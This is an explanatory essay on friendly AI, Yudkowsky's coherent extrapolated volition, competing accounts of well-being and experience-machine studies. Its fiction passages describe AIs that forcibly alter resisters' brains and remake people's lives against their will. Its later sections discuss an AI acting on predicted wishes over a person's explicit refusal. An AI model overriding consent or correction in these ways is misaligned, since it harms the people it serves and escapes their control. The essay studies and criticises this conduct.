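# What "friendly AI" means when people disagree about the good life

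## What "friendly AI" means and how an outcome is judged

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose actions are, on the whole, good for people. Writers usually apply the term to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, because its actions could determine how everyone else lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, brought the term into use in 2001. It has since come to mean both the imagined system and the study of how to build one.

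The definition depends on the word "good", and people disagree about what is good for them. Some think a life goes well when it is pleasant, others when people get what they want. Still others care about knowledge, friendship, virtue or closeness to God, and think a person who lacks these is missing something even if he is content. If an AI kept everyone content forever, people who think pleasure is what matters would call it friendly, while people who think knowledge and virtue are what matter would call it a disaster, even if both groups agreed on every fact about what it had done. Much of this is reasonable disagreement, which persists among informed people reasoning in good faith, so more information will not remove it.

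### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally defined a Friendly AI (with a capital F) as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The first part of the article attacks the picture of AI in films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, where machines turn hostile in human ways and the only remedy is a set of rules strong enough to restrain their nature. The article argues that a newly built mind has no nature for the rules to restrain. Its designers have to create one, and they need the system to want to be Friendly, because if it ever stops wanting that, they have already lost.

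Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length treatment published the following month, applied the term to an AI's outward behaviour and left the inner design open. He wrote that if you ask twenty futurists which behaviour counts as Friendly, you get twenty answers. He thought some of this disagreement would dissolve on inspection, and gave the example of an imaginary planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer, so a Friendly traffic controller can find out and direct the cars accordingly. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of an interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely as a question of how to achieve a shared aim.

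For the other disputes his working answer was "volition-based Friendliness". The AI avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to prevent them where it sees them, and otherwise tries to fulfil people's requests. This leaves each person to decide what is good. He also limited how much disagreement a design could tolerate. What any one person stood to gain or lose from the points still in dispute had to be tiny compared with the gain everybody shared. That comparison seems right for the choice between survival and extinction. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The comparison is much less clear when some people regard the shared gain as a loss.

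Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work into three problems: making an AI keep its goal while it rewrites its own code, choosing something nice for it to do, and finding a way to specify goals that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He thought the third was the hardest, since an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The essay uses "Friendliness" only for the second problem, the choice of goal. He compared that choice to the reason for flying to London, and the technical problems to how a Boeing 747 works, and he was impatient with people who argued about the destination while nobody could build the aircraft. But he granted that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail by doing nothing decent with its power, as he thought most successful revolutions had. The goal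 he suggested, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the AI should act where people's wishes would agree if they knew more and thought better.

Around 2014 "alignment" replaced "friendly" as the usual term. In an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, contributors date its first use in a paper by Yudkowsky's institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to a research agenda of that year, whose drafts switched to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November. It is unclear who coined the term. In another discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a contributor traces it to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but Russell has denied inventing it. The new term also shifted the question. A system has to be aligned with something, and many researchers now mean the intentions of whoever runs it. "Friendly"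 raises the separate question of whether those intentions are good for anybody.

### A village of 100

Suppose somebody offers a village of 100 people an AI that can do all the village's work, including farming, building, nursing and bookkeeping. Sixty villagers want to accept and have their days free, thirty want to keep their trades, and ten want to live without AI. Suppose also that the AI does exactly what its makers promise and harms nobody by accident, so the technical problems are solved and the only remaining question is what it should do.

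If the AI takes over all the work, sixty people get what they asked for and forty do not. Having it work only for those who want it would only partly solve the problem, because the villagers' wishes are partly about each other. One of the thirty is a potter who wants to make the pots the village uses. Once her neighbours can get better pots for free, her trade becomes a hobby. Similarly, if the AI runs the mill, the clinic and the water supply for everyone else, the ten may have to give up all three to live without it.

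Part of this quarrel may come from factual mistakes, as in the Dexter and Sinister case. If the sixty expect to enjoy themselves but would be bored within two years, the AI could warn them. If the ten are only afraid of accidents, it could show them the safety record. But the potter might accept a forecast that she would enjoy idleness more than work and still want to work, in which case nobody has made a factual mistake.

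### Motives, outcomes and relations

Whether an arrangement in the village is friendly depends partly on what "friendly" describes. It can describe the AI's motives (the goals it acts on), the outcome (how well people's lives go as a result), or the relation between the AI and the people (who can refuse, correct or get away from whom). The 2001 texts combine motives and outcomes. They define friendliness by outcomes but advise designers about motives, on the reasonable ground that a system far more capable than its makers will keep producing good outcomes only if it aims at them.

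An AI can pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI that aims only at having its contract renewed could nurse the sick very well. The outcome would be friendly even though the motive wasn't, and the patients would be safe only while the contract was worth having. An AI that sincerely aims at the villagers' good but has a mistaken idea of it could make the potter miserable by sending her on a permanent holiday. An AI that obeys every order and lets anyone switch it off has a respectful relationship with the villagers, but they could still use it to make themselves helpless.

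The relation between people and the AI can also be wrong when the rest of the outcome is good. Yudkowsky touched on this in 2001, when he denied that a Friendly AI would have to avoid acquiring great power. He argued that humans distrust concentrated power because they have an evolved tendency to abuse it, and that an AI without that tendency might hold unlimited power and never use it in a way that anyone found obnoxious. This argument is sound as a claim about outcomes, provided that the AI's motives are as he describes. But it doesn't address the objection to domination, which means living under a power that could interfere at will even if it never does. A villager who raises this objection is complaining that the AI gets to decide how to treat her, even though she has no complaint about the treatment itself.

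### Accounts of a good life

Judging an outcome requires an account of what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually call this well-being, and "flourishing" means nearly the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains it as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as distinct from what is good in some other way. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but not good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. The distinction matters for a powerful AI because such a system could fill the world with beautiful and admirable things and leave nobody better off.

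Most philosophers sort accounts of well-being into hedonism, desire accounts and objective lists. The division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still follows it, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Their best argument is that it is hard to name anything that benefits a person who never enjoys it in any way. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. This measure has an awkward consequence in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a soul in heaven chooses between eighty years as a fulfilled human being and life as an oyster, which feels very little but may live as long as the soul likes. If the human's average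 pleasure is *h* and the oyster's is *e*, the human total is 80*h* and the oyster's total after *L* years is *eL*, so the oyster has the larger total once *L* exceeds 80*h*/*e*. If human pleasure is a million times as intense, that takes 80 million years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept the result. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by ranking pleasures by quality too, so that no amount of animal pleasure adds up to the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if reading Shakespeare is better for some reason other than its pleasantness, pleasantness is not the only thing that counts.

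A hedonist would judge the village by how people will feel, not by what they say they want. If the potter would be happier idle after one bad year, the hedonist would conclude that idleness is good for her.

On the desire account, it is good for her only if she wants it, or would want it if informed. The best thing for a person is whatever would best fulfil her desires over her whole life. The account is attractive because it doesn't let an expert decide that something alien to a person is good for her. It also copes easily with a mixed village, since leisure can be good for the sixty and pottery good for the potter without either being wrong. An example from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay shows why the condition about information matters. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A does not help him, and there are several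 ways to explain why. A hedonist could say that he will be disappointed. Other explanations are that he will wish he had chosen differently, that he wanted the diamond and not the box, and that he would have picked B if he had known. These last three depend on what Fred wants or would want.

But circumstances shape desires. People who have little often learn to want little, a pattern the political theorist Jon Elster discussed as adaptive preferences. It seems odd to say that their lives go well because they have stopped hoping. An AI would make this worse, because the easiest way to satisfy the potter may be to influence her until she no longer cares about pots.

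Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, while philosophers more often name knowledge and friendship. List theorists argue from examples, such as a man whose friends despise him but hide it so well that he never finds out. He is happy, yet few parents would want his life for their child. A desire theorist can reply that the man wanted real affection and did not get it, so the example challenges desire theory only if he would not have cared whether the affection was real. Those who still think he is missing something good have reason to accept a list.

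The standard objection is that a life can count as good according to a list even if the person living it finds it empty. A villager with no interest in accomplishment may ask what makes it good for *her*, and "it is on the list" is a poor answer. It is also unclear how to weigh the items against each other, and value pluralists think that no single scale exists. The village case is hard to settle quickly with a list, because the thirty get engagement and accomplishment from their trades, but the sixty might get them from mountaineering.

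Perfectionists have a better answer to the villager. They hold that a good life develops and exercises human capacities, including virtue, and that knowledge and friendship belong on the list of goods because they develop and exercise those capacities. The classic argument is in the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A flute-player's good lies in playing the flute well, so if human beings have a characteristic activity, the human good lies in doing that activity well. Aristotle took the activity to be the exercise of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Aristotelian views as objective list theories, but this report treats them separately because they emphasize what people do over what they have. The usual objection is that being an excellent human being is different from having a life that is good for you. For example, a soldier who dies at twenty in an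 act of great courage may be an excellent human being and still have lost nearly everything.

Aristotle was a perfectionist, but his views do not clearly support the thirty. He held that people work to have leisure, ranked contemplation above every other activity, and remarked in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He might well have told the sixty to accept the AI, and then asked how they would use their free time.

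Unlike these accounts, none of which needs God, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) begins with God. This note on AI and human intelligence, from two departments of the Catholic Church, is about intelligence rather than well-being, but it contains a view of the good life. According to the note, human beings are called to communion with God, which is inseparable from communion with one another. Their intelligence is a gift for seeking truth, and the search finds its highest expression in openness to what lies beyond the physical world. They are also called to "till" and "keep" the earth. The note honours skilled work too, and one of its examples of human intelligence is the artisan who can see in inert matter a form that others cannot recognise.

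An AI that met every material need would leave most of that untouched, and the Vatican doubts that present systems can form authentic relationships. The note does not simply support the ten, because it treats technical skill as a gift of God too. Its great strength for a believer is that it explains how a comfortable life can miss its purpose. Its weakness as a standard for an AI that a whole village must share is that many of the hundred will reject its premises.

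A communal account places a person's good in her relationships with others. The *Mencius*, a Confucian text that records the teaching of a fourth-century BCE philosopher, has a passage that fits the village closely, in which people who have plenty still need to learn how to live well. Wise rulers had tamed the floods and taught the people to farm. The people then had full stomachs, warm clothes and comfortable houses, but without further teaching they came close to living like animals. So a sage-king appointed a minister to teach them human relationships: affection between parent and child, duty between ruler and minister, distinct roles for husband and wife, order between old and young, and trust between friends.

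Such an account explains why splitting the village into three settlements might be a loss even if all 100 people were satisfied with their share. Individualist accounts explain this badly. The objection is that the relationships assign people fixed roles, and an account on which a wife's good consists in filling her role is little help to a wife who rejects it.

The accounts agree about a great deal. All of them count agony, hunger and early death as ordinarily bad, so doctors can mostly do their work without settling which account is right. A family that goes from starvation to plenty gains pleasure, gets what it wants, and has time for study, prayer and friends. But going from plenty to the most pleasant life physically possible may mean losing the study, the prayer and the friends. So the more powerful the thing improving people's lives, the more the accounts disagree. Yudkowsky's hope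 that the disputed part would be tiny compared with the shared gain looks reasonable for the family's move out of starvation, but doubtful for the move beyond plenty.

### Autonomy, identity and the option to leave

Autonomy is directing one's life by one's own judgement and values. Identity is what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one, or at least preserves what matters in survival. An exit option is a real opportunity to leave an arrangement for an acceptable alternative. People may value any of these as part of a good life, as a means to one, or as a right that holds regardless of welfare. Their reason for valuing it greatly affects what an AI may do.

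In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so others who interfere will usually get it wrong. This argument treats autonomy as a means to her well-being. If an AI predicts the potter's satisfaction more accurately than she does, the argument no longer supports leaving the choice to her, and paternalism, interfering with her choices for her own good, begins to look reasonable. Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own. If this is a claim about what is good for her, then autonomy is part of a good life and still has value when the AI predicts better than she does, though a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. For example, if the potter's life is worth 50 for its enjoyment and 20 for being self-directed, an AI that took over all her decisions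 and raised the enjoyment to 80 would leave her 10 points better off. Someone who regards autonomy as a right would reject that trade however large the gain.

A rule against intervening without consent can leave people to suffer. Yudkowsky quoted Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which describes a society of software minds where nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes insane may spend tens of thousands of years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help. Egan's narrator calls this the price of autonomy. In a marginal note, Yudkowsky asked why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. Advance consent is a sensible fix, but a right against interference then needs further rules about whether the sane citizen's consent counts or the mad one's.

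Identity matters because an AI could change people as well as their surroundings. If it alters the potter's brain so that she loves leisure, she may have gained something, or somebody else may have taken her place. A benefit has to reach the person it is meant for, so on any of the accounts we must settle this before asking how good the new life is. Identity can matter in the other ways too. Some people want a coherent life, in which the later years make sense of the earlier ones. Continuity is also useful, since people whose aims may change overnight may never finish what they start. Yudkowsky listed involuntary alteration alongside involuntary pain and death among the things a Friendly AI must not cause, treating it much like the violation of a right.

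The option to leave matters most to the ten. As a means, it is valuable even to villagers who never use it, because being able to leave gives people some influence over whoever governs them, and because departures are evidence that something is wrong. It is harder to see the mere possibility of leaving as part of a good life, though a monk may think his staying is worth more because he is free to go. If leaving is a right, people would still have it even if everyone who left did worse.

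The option to leave has to be real, whatever the reason for valuing it. The ten can't realistically leave if the only land outside the village is desert, or if they would lose their share of the water. An AI that took their exit seriously would have to keep enough land, water and quiet out of its own reach for them to live on, even though they want nothing from it. Their children, who never chose to live without AI, would need a way back in.

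## An AI that keeps everyone safe and happy

If you ask people what a powerful AI should do for them, many will start with safety and happiness. An AI could grant this seemingly uncontroversial request in ways that would horrify most of the people who asked, and science fiction writers have described some of these outcomes in detail.

### Three ways to grant the request

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, and they ruin Underhill, who sells cruder robots. Then they stop people from doing anything dangerous. They forbid suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who resist, which leaves them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discovery led to a war that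 destroyed his planet. He designed them so that no human could misuse them, so he can't stop them either. When he and Underhill try and fail, the humanoids operate on him too, and he comes back with no memory of his old life, saying that he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

The humanoids work as designed. Their directive mentions both obeying and guarding, but whenever the two conflict, guarding takes priority. Suppose the potter in the village of 100 has a one in ten thousand chance each year of burning herself badly at her kiln. A humanoid would close the kiln to remove even that small risk, however much she wanted to make pots.

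An AI that aimed at pleasure would have no reason to leave Underhill miserable in his chair. It could stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain directly, or give him a simulated life full of love and success. Direct stimulation seems simpler, since the AI would not have to invent a life for him. But when the philosopher Kelly Inglis described a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure without a simulated world, only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought it a good future to aim for.

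The more sophisticated AI in Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) maximises people's future happiness, subject to 107 precautions that its programmer thought of. It has made Mars and Venus habitable, moved the men to one and the women to the other, and given them new companions who suit them better than their old partners did. Stephen Grass, who was happily married, wakes up on the men's planet and protests. The AI answers, in dialogue quoted in the online essay *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, that it can predict every argument he will make. It knows exactly how people would have wished it to be built, but it "was not programmed to care", and it calls itself evil. One of the precautions is that it must die once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death. The count has already reached 89.8 per cent, but the AI's death will not undo its changes to the planets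 and the marriages.

The essay objects that a programmer wise enough to write 107 precautions would surely also have told the AI to reprogram itself as people would wish if they knew the consequences. An AI that understands happiness could presumably understand that instruction too. This is a fair complaint about the plot. But as the essay also points out, the programmer may have to give the AI its goal before it can understand such an instruction. By the time it understands what Stephen wants, it already has a goal of its own, and knowing what he wants gives it no reason to want the same.

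### Incomplete lists

Yudkowsky had given a general explanation of such failures in his 2004 essay, where he was arguing against people who wanted to govern an AI by a short list of moral principles. He wrote human concerns as a sum,

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x),

where *x* is a possible future and each term scores it on one concern. The number 245 simply stands for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Suppose that a programmer manages to give the AI rough copies of the first ten, V1 to V10. The copies will be wrong in places, but Yudkowsky told his readers to forget that and think about U11 to U245, which the AI disregards completely. If liberty is among them, the AI may keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, as the humanoids do.

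The AI will give up any amount of a concern missing from its list for the slightest gain in a listed one. Suppose people have 245 concerns, the AI has 245 units of effort to spend, and spending *n* units on a concern produces √*n* units of value. Spending one unit on each concern produces 245 units of value. An AI with only ten concerns on its list spends 24.5 units on each and produces about 4.95 units of value from each, or 49.5 in all. People get nearly five times as much value from those ten concerns but none from the other 235, so the total value falls by about four fifths.

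Yudkowsky admitted that human minds do not work by sums like this. He also thought the example was too kind to the list-makers, who usually want to give the AI ten moral statements without the emotions that tell humans how to interpret them. He considered a world like Williamson's unlikely, because somebody that careless would probably also kill everyone by getting the engineering wrong.

In 2009 he made the stronger claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth because its makers left out one component of human value. His best-known example is boredom. An AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever.

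This claim does not follow from the sum. If the AI in the example above has 244 of the 245 concerns, it produces about 244.5 units of value, so the loss is trivial. Value is fragile only if some concerns are needed for the others to have any value, as they would be if we multiplied the terms, since a single zero would make the product zero. Consciousness is plausibly one of these, since comfort is worth nothing to people who can't feel it, and boredom may be another. Naughtiness, which Yudkowsky also lists among the things he values, probably isn't. The claim also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to push a neglected concern close to zero, and that the concern doesn't survive as a means to something else. An AI that wants people to be happy might let them keep their friends because friends make them happy, but only until it finds an easier way to make them happy.

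A hedonist can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. She thinks pleasure is the only item on the complete list of what makes a life good, so in her view an AI that has copied the list correctly has left nothing out.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against her is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You can choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you will not know that they come from a machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. In a 1989 version, trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines.

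If only pleasure and pain affect how well your life goes, Nozick's experience machine offers you a better life and you have no reason to refuse it. Most people think they do have a reason, so something besides pleasure and pain must matter. Nozick suggested that we want to do things, not only experience doing them, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that somebody floating in a tank is not brave, kind or any other sort of person. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". An article in the New Statesman (2025) repeats the phrase, then raises the possibility that people refuse only because they are comfortable as they are.

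The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the argument is weak as a proof, since most people value wealth and it doesn't follow that everybody should. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because reality is good for them. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and Nozick had not asked anybody why they refused.

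### Testing the intuition

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education described his scenario, a stranger comes to your door, explains that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. In the group told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent chose to leave. Half chose to leave in the group told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, as did 54 per cent in the group told nothing about their real lives.

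If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, most of the second and third groups should have left. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. But that bias alone should have led nearly everyone to stay, and only about half did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 per cent figure, which comes from students whose alternative was a prison cell, so the reversal looks much more dramatic than it was.

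There is good evidence that the bias exists. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which researchers gave students a mug or a chocolate bar at random and let them swap for free. About half should have preferred the other item, but only about 10 per cent swapped. The question is how much of the refusal to plug in this bias explains. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave Nozick's own scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 84 per cent refused to plug in. He then wrote a version with fewer distractions, in which students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. This time 54.5 per cent of 77 students recommended the machine.

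Weijers (2018) divided this shift of about 40 points into its causes in a later set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Cleaning up the scenario accounted for 16 points and choosing for a stranger for 12. The last 12 came from removing the status quo by giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and real life. On these figures, status quo bias explains 12 of the 40 points, or up to 24 if choosing for a stranger also reduces people's attachment to their own lives. Nearly half the students still chose the less enjoyable real life for Boris, the stranger.

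Some of the 16 points came from people who ignored the scenario's rules. According to the encyclopedia, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study did so for reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the professional philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople.

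Relationships matter as well. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have stayed to keep the people they knew. Weijers tested this on American adults recruited online. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine for one. He told another 101 that all their friends and relatives had already gone into their own machines, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept. These results come from slides, not a peer-reviewed paper, and the change also made reality lonelier and so less pleasant. But if concern for other people explains the difference, the result does not obviously help hedonism. The machine supplied improved versions of everyone's friends, which would feel at least as good as the originals, so a person who stays out for the sake of her actual friends cares about something other than how her life feels.

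People also object less to artificial pleasure if they can have it while staying in contact with the real world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29 per cent would accept the machine, 53 per cent a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent a pill that improved their abilities. The pill raises a different question from Nozick's, since someone who takes it still sees the world as it is, but the difference in acceptance is useful for an AI choosing between machines and pills.

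In most of these studies the machine offers a much more pleasant life than reality does, so a person can choose the machine and still think that reality counts for something. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris, the character in the scenario. Rowland did not let people answer that it made no difference, as a convinced hedonist would have, and the encyclopedia thinks this omission severely undermines the study. The omission seems less damaging than that, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

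Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a better objection to comparisons of this kind, which they call the freebie problem. When people give up nothing by choosing reality, they may choose it just in case it matters. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true still has a slight reason to pick the real life. So Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Lin (2015), who also favours comparing lives with identical experiences, concludes in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out, which is about as much as the experiments support.

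### What hedonists can say

Hedonists who rely on status quo bias have to show that attachment to the status quo is a mistake, and sometimes it isn't. A father who would not exchange his daughter for a slightly more charming child has this attachment, and nobody thinks he is mistaken. Stephen Grass is in the same position. The AI could tell him that he prefers Helen to his new companion only because he met Helen first, and it might be right, but such preferences are an ordinary part of loving someone. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to people who find real fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. This is evidence that simulated experiences can be good for people, which most of Nozick's supporters could accept.

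Another reply is that people are thinking about morality when they should be thinking about their own good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that a real life of discovery and love contributes something to the world and a simulated copy does not, so we call the real one better and mistake this for a judgement about the person's own welfare. This probably happens, since participants in the studies often mentioned duties to their families even though they were told to set these aside. But the reply works less well for cases where nobody else gains anything, such as the man whose friends secretly despise him.

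The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that our desire for reality is a product of our desire for pleasure. In his view, we learned to want true beliefs and real friends because they usually make us happier, and we go on wanting them in the rare cases where they don't. This may well be how the desire arose. But a desire for something that really is good for us could arise the same way, so the origin of the desire doesn't settle whether it is mistaken.

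A hedonist can also accept that the machine is better for us. This position is consistent, and it appeals most to people whose lives are bad. In Weijers's survey, respondents who had recently felt depressed were more willing to plug in, though he warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Judging the outcome

For a hedonist, the AI that gives everyone constant pleasure is friendly. More strangely, she would have to say that the humanoids' mistake is that they don't operate on everybody, since Underhill is wretched and Sledge is happy after his operation. She would also have to side with the AI against Stephen if its forecast is right. If grief lowers his happiness by 100 units in the first year and the new companion raises it by 5 in each of the next fifty years, he gains 150 units overall.

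On the desire account, a great deal depends on whether the AI offers the machine or imposes it. The surveys suggest that a sizeable minority would want it, perhaps a majority if their families had already entered it. On this account, the machine would be good for those who still wanted it when fully informed and bad, at least at first, for everyone else.

The case is harder if the potter ends up content. Suppose the AI plugs her in against her will, and she then wants only to stay. Derek Parfit described a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you with a strong desire every morning for another dose, which is always available. If fulfilling each desire made a life better, this addiction would be good for you, but hardly anybody believes that. Parfit's remedy was to look at people's preferences about their lives as a whole. That doesn't settle the potter's case, because she prefers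 a life of making pots before she goes in and the machine afterwards. The AI can't justify plugging her in by pointing to her later preference, because it produced that preference and could have produced the other.

Objective-list theorists usually count pleasure among the good things, so they can grant that the people in the tanks have something good. They would say that these people lack knowledge, accomplishment and friends, and that being content does not supply these goods. Stephen's case is harder for them because his companion seems to be a conscious person who loves him, and he is free to learn and work on Mars. If the list just includes love, he has exchanged one instance of it for another, perhaps a better one. To explain what he lost, these theorists have to include loyalty to a particular person on the list.

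A perfectionist would find the humanoids worst of all, because they leave people nothing to do. Sledge was a great scientist and can no longer remember any of it. He feels fine, but that would not satisfy Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind all his life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. The *Mencius* leads to a similar verdict, because the humanoids provide full stomachs and warm houses but remove the duties people have to one another. Stephen's AI has also deliberately broken up husbands and wives. A believer who thinks human beings exist to seek truth and God would ask whether anyone in a tank could still do so.

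Sledge's case also raises the question of identity. If the happy man who comes back from surgery is somebody else, the humanoids have ended Sledge's life without helping him. The philosopher Ben Bramble has made the same objection to the experience machine, since it has to erase memories to make its illusions convincing. The encyclopedia replies that Nozick meant us to assume that the person survives. We can assume this in a thought experiment, but an AI that did this to real people would have to find out whether they survive.

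Contentment also removes the main evidence that something has gone wrong. Stephen's AI is about to die because nearly everyone is furious with it. If it had first altered people's brains so that they woke up on Mars delighted, almost nobody would have asked for its death, and the precaution would never have taken effect.

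## An AI that does what humanity would want on reflection

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" knew what kind of AI people would have wished for but had no reason to care. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, would make that wish the AI's goal. When he published it, he warned that he might scrap it in 2005, but it became the best-known attempt to say what an AI should do when its makers don't fully trust their own values.

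### What people ask for and what they would want

An AI that gave people what they want now would often fail to help them. The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage is doomed. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a worse problem. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so a very powerful AI with the goal of satisfying as many desires as possible might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

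Muehlhauser and Helm recommend aiming at the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. According to the philosopher Don Loeb (1995), such theories combine two intuitions: that a person's good must have some connection with what motivates her, and that her motives are a better guide to it when she understands the facts.

Fred wanted the diamond but chose box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, his *volition* is for box B, where the diamond is. This is an easy case, since learning where the diamond is would barely change Fred. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might have given up many of his original beliefs. His present wishes are still relevant, because he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips,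 even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

The programmers have to define a procedure for estimating what Fred would want, because nobody can read a volition directly off a brain. This procedure, which Yudkowsky called a *dynamic*, starts from a model of Fred's mind and everything the AI knows about the world. A dynamic can be a bad one. Yudkowsky remarked that somebody could define a dynamic that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. So the proposal depends on which changes to Fred count as improvements.

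### Four improvements

The simplest condition is that Fred "knew more", which covers the diamond example. In the village of 100, the sixty people who want their days free would learn whether they would enjoy having them free.

Next, the AI considers what people would want if they "thought faster", which includes thinking longer and better. Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week of thought, a simpler way to get it. The villagers disagree about whether the AI should do all the work or none of it. With more thought, they might prefer that it do only the night shifts.

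The AI also considers what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI can see that Fred's real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow the hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition. Yudkowsky used "humane" for what human beings wish they were, as distinct from what they are. Most of the moral improvement in CEV comes from this step. Because the step relies entirely on people's own ideals, it would do little to protect Steve if Fred wished to be more hateful.

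Finally, the AI works out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". People form their views around other people, so modelling each person alone would show what they would think after years in isolation. The AI therefore has to predict how people would influence one another, though it could disregard influences they wouldn't want to count, such as the appeal of trashy television. This part should please anyone who accepts the communal view of the *Mencius*. After years of conversation, the potter's neighbours might understand why she wants them to use her pots, or she might understand why they don't care.

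### How far to trust the estimate

Yudkowsky named three ways an estimate can be unreliable, including spread and muddle. *Spread* is unpredictability. If the potter's apprentice is equally likely to stay a potter or become a mountaineer, depending on whom she meets, her volition about pottery has a large spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only when you don't have one. Many of the sixty may be muddled in this way, if they would miss their jobs when idle and complain about them when working.

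*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that people who help each other should act only on wishes the other person would readily accept once they were explained. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky exempted the AI because he thought the rule guards against human failings, since people predict each other badly and like to meddle. He had defended giving an AI unlimited power in much the same way, and the same objection applies here, because Fred can still complain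 that he said no, however well the AI predicts him.

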